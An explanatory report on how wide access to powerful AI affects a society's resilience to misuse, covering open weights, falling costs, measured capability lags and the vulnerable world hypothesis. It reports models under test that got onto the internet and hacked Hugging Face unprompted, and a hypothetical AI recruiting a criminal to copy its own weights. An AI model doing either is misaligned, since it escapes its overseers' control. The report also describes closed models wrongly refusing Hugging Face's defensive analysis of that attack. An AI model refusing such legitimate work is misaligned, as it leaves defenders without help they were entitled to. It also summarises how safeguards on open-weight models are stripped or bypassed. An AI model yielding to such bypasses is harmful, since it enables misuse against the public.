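# How widespread access to powerful AI changes a society's resilience to deliberate misuse

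## What do widespread access, misuse and resilience mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text, program computers and answer scientific questions cost a great deal to develop, so at first only a few companies control the most capable ones. Within months or a few years, models of similar ability usually become cheap and available to almost anyone, including the small number of people who want to do harm. Diffusion is this spread of a given capability from its first developers to more and more people. People disagree about whether it leaves a society safer or more exposed, because those who protect computer networks and public health get the new tools too.

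### Closed and open models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that led the field two years ago may look ordinary today, but it still has all the capabilities it had then, and anyone who has since obtained it can use them.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you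 deal with only under their control and others let you take home and use as you please.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts in over 30 countries, lists seven levels of access. They range from models that no outsider can use, through phone apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, training data and code are all published without restriction. An open-weight model need not be open source in this fullest sense. For misuse, it matters most whether people can download the model, because the developer can't see or control what they do with it afterwards.

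That loss of control affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. These include refusals that the model learned in training, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but users can remove them cheaply. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under a search term for such altered versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Users often find wordings that get past the safeguards on closed models too, but the developers of those models can respond. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported them and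 used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Publishing weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy someone else kept. The developer also cannot push a fix to every copy, as it can with a closed model.

### How a capability spreads

The most common way to get access is through a paid or free service. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week at the start of 2026. Most of them had no interest in the models' weights, so a closed model can be very widely available. But its users get the capability with the developer's safeguards still attached.

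Downloadable weights are a second route to widespread access. Anyone who has a copy can keep using the model, whatever its developer later decides. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all published some models this way, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have become particularly important suppliers.

Falling cost works differently, because it lets newcomers build a capability themselves. Chips get cheaper, and better training methods need less computation for the same result. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose training cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models, each with more computation than GPT-3. The cost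 of running a model matters too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind frontier models.

Wider access does not necessarily make everyone equally capable. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which each actor gets more performance for its money. The biggest spenders also gain from the performance effect, and Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect it to help them keep their lead. Capabilities that were once at the frontier become widely available while a few firms develop stronger ones. Those firms, and any defenders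 they choose to help, may then know about a dangerous capability before most attackers can use it.

A developer can also copy a stronger model's abilities without having its weights, through distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the answers of a "teacher". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Google, NVIDIA and many other companies joined, defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique but concedes that unlawful extraction from closed models is a valid concern. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the matter, wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. In July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such operations can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

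Finally, weights can spread through theft or leaks. Meta's Llama model leaked online in 2023, a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, though they doubt that AI data centers could keep out the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would get the frontier model itself rather than an imitation, and could strip its safeguards. If the thief kept the model private, only one more actor would gain the capability.

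### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person or group to cause harm. The system may work exactly as its designers intended; *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the risk to human intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also classifies risks by which party, if any, intends harm. A hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure is misusing it, whereas it is an accident if an AI system running a power grid burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

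An AI system can also knowingly act against its developer's intent. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported a case that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment when the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to achieve the test's goal, without being told to do so. The same break-in would have been misuse if a criminal had ordered it, and the damage would have been much the same.

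Shah and colleagues count as misuse only uses that go against the developer's wishes. That definition suits a company protecting its own product, but it is too narrow for a society, which must also deal with gangs or governments that build or adapt models for attacks. Shah and colleagues also accept that their categories overlap. For instance, an AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights.

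Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose 4 in 100 untrained people could finish a difficult task with a search engine and textbooks, and 10 in 100 could with an AI model. The uplift is 6 percentage points. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only the baseline tools, so the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline includes existing models, a new model may add little and so look harmless. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of such small steps, each acceptable when judged alone, can add up to a large increase in risk.

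### Adaptation and resilience

How much damage attackers do depends on the defenses they face. The offense-defense balance is how effective a given investment in attack is against a given investment in defense, for a particular kind of attack. It favors defenders when a small investment in defense defeats a large investment in attack. A new tool can shift the balance either way. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them.

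Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as changes outside the AI models that reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. The definition holds fixed what the models can do and who has them, so adaptation includes only the other changes a society could make.

Road safety is an everyday example of adaptation. The companion essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall from around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars had not become slower, but speed limits, safety campaigns, a new intolerance of drunk driving, seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones all helped to reduce deaths. The parallel with AI is imperfect in two ways. Seatbelts and crumple zones are part of the car, so they resemble the safeguards in a model more than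 they resemble adaptation. Roads also became safer over decades, whereas AI capabilities spread in months or years.

Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt to, withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI. Bernardi and colleagues use the word only for the capacity to adapt, while Bengio and colleagues include the capacity to resist, absorb and recover from shocks. The broader sense is more useful for judging how much harm misuse causes. For example, installing backup power in a hospital is an adaptation, and a country is resilient if it has the money, expertise and institutions to notice that its hospitals need backup power and to install it in time.

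### A simple accounting of harm

For any one kind of attack, these ideas fit into a single line:

**expected yearly harm = people with the capability × share who attempt harm × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success**

In a hypothetical case of fraud, a million people have the necessary capability, and 1 in 10,000 of them tries it in a given year, which makes 100 attempts. If 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If wider access to AI raises the number of people with the capability to 20 million and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to $20 million a year. If banks then cut the success rate to 1% and halve the loss per success, it falls to $2 million, which is still twice the starting figure.

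By definition, diffusion raises the number of people with the capability. It also raises the chance of success wherever the AI provides uplift, and it may raise the damage, for example by letting one person strike many targets at once. Its effect on the share who attempt harm is less clear, because the people who gain the capability may be more or less inclined to cause harm than those who already had it. Resilience lowers the other three factors. A credible threat of punishment discourages attempts, good defenses make them fail, and quick recovery limits the damage (Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptations along these lines). Limits on access reduce the number of people with the capability. So do safeguards, because someone whose harmful requests a model reliably refuses does not have the capability in the relevant sense.

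Each factor after the first is a ratio (attempts per person, successes per attempt, damage per success), so by arithmetic the product always equals the total harm. The formula therefore predicts nothing on its own, but it is useful for making people state which factor they expect to change.

The factors also affect one another. An attack that becomes easier draws in people who would not otherwise have tried, so the share rises along with the chance of success. The newcomers may be unskilled, in which case the number of attempts grows while the average success rate falls. A run of successful attacks leads victims to spend more on defense. It is therefore unsafe to multiply one factor by twenty, as in the fraud example, and assume the others stay the same.

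Expected cost also doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster has the same expected cost as $10 million of petty fraud every year. A society can live with the fraud but may not recover so easily from the disaster, which is a reason to look at rare, very damaging attacks separately.

### The dispute

Wider access to AI helps defenders as well as attackers, and better-equipped defenders reduce both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Microsoft and its co-signers make this their main argument, saying that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers use, and that many teams looking for flaws will find and fix more of them than a few companies can. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their case. Closed models refused to help the company examine the attack because they misclassified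 the work as an attack, so its staff ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But this is only one incident, and a closed model whose developer had vetted Hugging Face beforehand might have worked as well. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubts that broad access must favor defense. In biology, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defense such as a mass vaccination program takes years even when it goes well. Both sides have products to sell, but their best examples come from different fields and both could be right, so the net effect of wider access has to be assessed separately for each field.

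## How quickly do the strongest AI capabilities become available to everyone?

The speed at which access widens matters whether it favors attackers or defenders. Hospitals and software companies can prepare at an ordinary pace if a dangerous capability takes ten years to reach the public, but most can't if it takes four months. Measurements from 2026 put open-weight models roughly four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill and how the gap is measured. The economics of training explain why capabilities spread at all, but on their own they would suggest a much slower pace.

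### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. Hardware turns the money into a number of computing operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p*:

**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

Performance here is a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something a model can do in the world, such as write a working program, once its performance is high enough. A capability can appear suddenly even though performance improves smoothly.

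Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. A fixed budget therefore buys more performance each year (the performance effect), and a fixed level of performance requires a smaller budget (the access effect). Over four years, the two trends together imply a fall in cost of about 160-fold (4-fold from hardware times 40-fold from algorithms). Actual costs fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 for training an image classifier to 93% accuracy.

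Suppose a new capability first requires a $1 billion training run, and costs keep falling at the same pace, about 3.6-fold a year. A company with $10 million to spend could train a model with that capability after about three and a half years, and a person with $10,000 could do so after about nine. But by the time the company can train its model, the leading developer's $1 billion buys what $100 billion would have bought at the start. The leading developer still has a hundred times more to spend than the company, so it will probably reach the next capability first.

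Developers behind the leader catch up if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more computation has barely improved them since. The leader cannot improve past the ceiling, while falling costs let everyone else reach it. Diminishing returns have a similar, weaker effect. A ceiling removes one source of protection against misuse, because the leaders can no longer build defensive tools on models clearly better than the attackers'. The leaders may still be able to run more copies, or faster ones. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance for the kind of attack.

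In practice, leading companies also increase their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Frontier companies have also stopped publishing most of their methods, so some efficiency improvements stay with them. The higher spending and the unpublished methods should both widen the gap.

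Yet the measured lag is only months. The example with the three budgets assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, a simplification that Pilz and colleagues later drop. In practice, hardly anyone needs to train a model, because when one well-funded developer publishes its weights, a capability that cost many millions of dollars to create becomes available to everybody the same day. The lag therefore depends mainly on how far the best-funded open-weight developers trail the leaders.

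### Measuring the lag in hacking skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and 8 suited an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

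AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long intrusion by themselves. One of these intrusions has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

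The open models were also much cheaper to run. On the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, and actual costs may vary.

AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also lack active defenders, and when a model gets stuck, the cause could be a lack of hacking skill or an inability to follow a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also couldn't tell whether open models would soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

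In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. When Anthropic tested it on the same flaws, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). So on this benchmark, at least, an ability that Anthropic had announced in April was free to download in August.

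Anthropic sells closed models, so its comparisons warrant some caution. A broader measure, the cyber capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, shows a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

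### Why the estimates differ

Between January and late May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on its index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. By this test, an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the statistical resamplings of the data. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

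A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, also according to Epoch AI. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

The choice of tests affects the measured lag at least as much. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that earlier model four months behind on cyber tasks but about six months behind overall. The model scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on a public software-engineering benchmark and 36 points below it on an unpublished one that CAISI had built. Part of that difference comes from the benchmarks' different tasks, but developers can also prepare for a public test in ways they can't for a private one.

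*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also finds that open models lag further behind on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). It suggests that the lag in real work may be even longer, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from. It also identifies some biases that would exaggerate the gap. For instance, to protect private questions, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where the models sometimes perform slightly worse.

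The sources disagree on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that the cyber lag shrank. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the general lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than its later figure.

These estimates also describe only the past, since they measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. A hospital or a software company would rather know when open models will match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens. If the best closed models have just improved sharply, that lag may be quite different from the last one.

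Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the published one. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI can only score a model with enough public results. Suppose a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The published lag is four months, but the capability has existed for seven. The extra three months help defenders only if the company warns them or lets them use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

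Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, that puts the lag at about 4.4 months. But Mozilla compares models running on hosted services. The files of Kimi K3 alone take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup has 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points lower than the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower. People with ordinary computers therefore wait longer (up to a year, by Epoch AI's earlier estimate), rent machines, or use a hosting company's copy.

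### What happens to the price

Access depends on price as well as availability, because somebody who can afford to use a capability once may not be able to afford it a thousand times. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, excluding training, has been falling about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score over time on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Under 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

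The rate of decline varied considerably around the average. According to Pplware's account of the full report, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, costs fell by about 40% a quarter for games and about 50% for mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 66% a quarter, and had slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. The table shows what such rates would mean for a task that costs $1,000 today.

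| Rate of decline | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (the average) | $77 | $5.92 | $0.46 |
| 39% a quarter (slowest of the five benchmarks) | $138 | $19 | $2.65 |
| 32% a quarter (the pace for two-year-old capabilities) | $214 | $46 | $10 |

If the price falls at the average rate, someone with $10,000 could attempt the task 10 times today, 130 times next year and nearly 1,700 times the year after. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the price falls by 99% in three years. For an attack that rarely works, the additional attempts may matter more than any improvement in the model.

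Few people would save exactly this much, because real users don't switch every time a cheaper model appears, and a model trained for a benchmark may do less well on actual work. Other estimates vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. A low price also doesn't always mean access without safeguards, since the cheapest model for a task may be closed. If it is open-weight, the safeguards depend on whoever runs it.

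### Why nobody can take back a release

A release is permanent because recalling a model would mean finding and deleting every copy, including unknown copies on private machines. Copying costs almost nothing, so even a short period online can make a release permanent.

Users can remove a model's trained refusals with little effort because the knowledge behind a refused answer is still in the weights. They don't have to teach the model anything. Anthropic's researchers tested this by making an altered copy of GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that the copy had weaker refusals and could still do most of its normal tasks.

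People often don't need to alter an open-weight model to get past its safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of the unaltered GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which did not work on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. GLM-5.2 did somewhat better in CAISI's tests, refusing most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. CAISI regards such results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because the tests measure only what a user can get by asking.

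Publishing a model's weights differs from other product decisions because the developer can't reverse it. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to act on a bad result. But developers don't always discover every dangerous capability by then, and users may later find ways to get more out of the same weights. A developer who is unsure can delay publication.

The same permanence is part of the appeal of open weights. A company or laboratory that builds on them has a tool that no supplier can alter or discontinue, and it can keep its data to itself. A published model also stays the same after release unless somebody improves it, so how much danger an old model poses depends on whether defenders keep patching software with newer and better models.

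### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

How soon the public gets strong models depends largely on a few companies choosing to publish the weights. Meta and Alibaba have both done so, but Epoch AI's data from May 2026 list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both then weeks old, as available only through a service. If the other leading open-weight developers also withheld the weights of their new models, the public would have to wait until training became cheap enough for someone else to train and publish a comparable model. That took years in the example with the three budgets.

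A shortage of computing power might also hold these developers back. The best open-weight models now come from China, which has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, so efficient methods, published research or distillation must be making up much of the difference. If distillation is the main reason, a crackdown on it could lengthen the lag considerably. It is hard to say by how much, because none of the measurements above separates what developers copied from what they worked out for themselves.

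Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with very capable models could use them to improve their chips and algorithms, and so increase their lead. Others might then stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew, because the frontier would advance further each month. Companies can also hold a model back. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. The research organization RAND has modeled what access controls can contribute.

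Theft or a leak could shorten the lag to almost nothing for a particular model, and employees who change companies take methods with them. Performance ceilings would also shorten it, without any deliberate decision. A fraudulent email only has to fool its reader, so once a model can write one that does, further progress at the frontier adds little. For that kind of crime, a year-old free model may be about as useful as the best closed model.

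## Does giving more people more power raise the stakes of good and harmful acts alike?

When a capability spreads, most of the people who gain it want to do things like run a business, pass an exam or look after a sick parent, and very few want to hurt strangers. For many technologies, wider access therefore probably does much more good than harm. But with the most destructive technologies, one person's harmful act could outweigh the good done by everyone else.

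### The symmetric view

A general-purpose tool helps its users do whatever they already intend. If 999 people in a town of 1,000 each do $1,000 of good a year and the other person does $100,000 of damage, the town comes out $899,000 ahead. If a new tool then makes everyone ten times as effective, the damage rises to $1 million, but the town's net gain rises to almost $9 million. On this view, a society that was doing well before a technology spread will do better afterwards.

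OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) similarly says that AI can help everyone pursue their goals, that society as a whole will benefit, and that users should have very broad latitude.

Supporters of wide access also worry about the effects of restricting it. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways, and contrasts defending society with empowering society to defend itself. If only a few organizations have the strongest tools, fewer people can misuse them, but the rest of society is less able to resist an organization that does. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is very worried about what individuals could destroy with AI, but thinks that the use of AI to seize power, most likely by governments and other large actors, probably deserves more worry.

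The town gains overall only if the tool multiplies good and harm by about the same factor. If it made the 999 people ten times as effective and the one harmful person a hundred times as effective, the damage would be $10 million and the town would have a net loss of $10,000 a year. The example also works only if gains and losses are sums of money that can offset each other, which is true of fraud or theft but not of every kind of harm.

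### Why good and harm may not cancel out

The benefits of widespread access to AI mostly add up across many people, so the total hardly changes if one person in a million never uses an AI tutor. But if the technology is destructive enough, the overall outcome may depend on whether one person in a million uses it to attack.

A single person can also do extraordinary good. One researcher might discover a vaccine that saves millions of lives, or a way to stop an attack. But large benefits usually need a lot of cooperation. Factories have to make the vaccine, clinics have to deliver it and patients have to agree to take it, whereas an attacker doesn't need anyone's agreement. Some harms also spread by themselves, as Bill Joy pointed out in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). An engineered organism, for example, can multiply after it is released, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once.

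Some losses are also permanent, and a society that collapses for good has no later gains to make up for it. Suppose a society doubles its wealth every decade but runs a 5% risk each decade of a collapse from which it never recovers. After a century, its average wealth across all possible outcomes is 613 times what it started with, but there is a 40% chance that it has collapsed and has nothing. After a thousand years, the chance that it still exists is 0.6%. Societies can recover from most misuse, though, and for such harms the symmetric view remains a good starting point.

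Individuals have rarely had the power to cause irreversible harm on a large scale. Joy argued that this was because nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, while chemical and biological weapons programs tended to need large operations. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let people cause such harm with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

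Amodei suggests that the ability to carry out a biological attack and the motive to do so may be negatively correlated, which has protected everyone. Someone with the ability today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. People with the motive usually lack the skill. Amodei expects AI to break this correlation by giving an expert's ability to people who could never have acquired it themselves.

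### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version of the argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since nobody can un-invent a technology. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

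Bostrom's example of a black ball is "easy nukes", an imagined case in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so difficult to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons even now.

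In Bostrom's story, Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep the discovery secret. But his colleagues won't stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the physicists try to guess what the secret is, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad discover it independently. The government can stop glass production and confiscate glass and batteries, but it can't find all of them. Eventually, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities. The story ends optimistically with a brutal police state that keeps some order, or pessimistically with society disintegrating until nobody can build a bomb.

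Physics happened to make nuclear weapons hard to build, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that every future discovery will be as forgiving. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

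- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** Countries have no reliable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

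Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. Neither world war killed close to that share of humanity. He sets the threshold below extinction because even people who distrust government surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent disasters of this size.

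Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is the one that concerns individuals. It involves a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Some of his other vulnerabilities involve states with strong reasons to strike first, or billions of people who each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gases.

A more destructive technology can count as a Type-1 vulnerability even if it is harder to use. Bostrom compares two imaginary weapons that five semi-skilled people could each make with a year of work. If the weapon is a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and so would civilization. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group anywhere has to succeed. A weapon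 that destroys only one city also counts if it is so easy to make that hundreds of people would each use one.

Widespread access to AI mainly affects how easy it is to cause destruction. An AI system that guides an ordinary person through expert work doesn't make a weapon more destructive, but it could turn a weapon that civilization can survive into one that it can't. AI that invents new weapons would also increase destructiveness.

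Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the disadvantages of the remedies he examines, which include mass surveillance. The hypothesis is also not about any particular technology, so someone who accepts it still has to ask whether AI, or anything AI makes easier, is a black ball.

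### How likely is at least one attempt?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. A simple calculation shows what a share of that size would mean as a capability spreads. Let *N* be the number of people with the capability and *p* the chance that any one of them attempts an attack in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*, so if people decide independently:

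**chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If *p* is one in a million and 10,000 people have the capability, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1% a year, or just under 10% over a decade. With a million capable people, it is 63% a year. The average is then one attempt a year, but some years have two or three and 37% have none. With 100 million capable people, the average is about 100 attempts a year, and a year without one is practically impossible.

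The result depends just as much on *p*, which nobody has measured:

| People with the capability | *p* = 1 in 100 million | *p* = 1 in a million | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1% | 63% | about 100 attempts |
| 100 million | 63% | about 100 attempts | about 10,000 attempts |

Only the product of *N* and *p* matters, so a guess for *p* that is a hundred times too high has the same effect as counting a hundred times too many capable people. Published guesses for *p* differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses values from one in a thousand to one in a billion in worked examples, and describes an earlier model by Cooper that assumed one in 10 million. Bostrom's one in a million can't be compared directly with these values because it is a share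 of people, not a yearly rate. If one person in a million would attack, on average once every 20 years, the yearly rate is one in 20 million.

Sotos uses the calculation to estimate how long a civilization lasts. He assumes that the first attempt ends civilization. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *p*)^(*Ny*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*N* × *p*) years. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos calculates that if 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time is 231 years. With 30,000 such people, it is 23 years.

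A median of 231 years can make the risk seem more distant than it is. Even with 3,000 capable people, the cumulative risk passes 1% after just over three years and 5% after 17. The median also assumes that the number of capable people never grows. If that number started at 3,000 and doubled every year, the median would fall to a little over seven years under Sotos's formula for a growing population.

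These survival times are so short partly because the model assumes that every attempt succeeds, whereas most people who try something difficult fail. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, the median for a constant 3,000 people would be 20 times longer, at about 4,600 years. Sotos accounts for defenses by counting only people who could get past them, so a good enough defense reduces *N*, possibly to zero. Cooper's model gives a mean of 8,000 years before extinction, but it counts a species as extinct only once fewer than 4,000 individuals remain, so a civilization could lose almost everyone and still count as surviving.

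The result also depends on the assumption that attackers act independently. If the would-be attackers among a million capable people always acted in groups of ten, one person a year would still take part in an attempt on average, but there would be only one attempt every ten years. The yearly chance of at least one attempt would fall from 63% to under 10%. But people also imitate each other, and Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of the "easy nukes" kind, the idea would occur to many more people. Imitation doesn't change the chance of a first attack, but it makes a second and third much more likely.

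Uncertainty about *p* also creates a kind of dependence between people, because the same unknown *p* applies to everyone. Suppose it is equally likely that two people in a million would attempt an attack each year and that nobody ever would. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attempt in a year among a million people is 43%, compared with 63% if *p* were known to be one in a million. Among 100 million people, the chance is 50% rather than near certainty, because the number of people able to attack makes no difference if nobody wants to.

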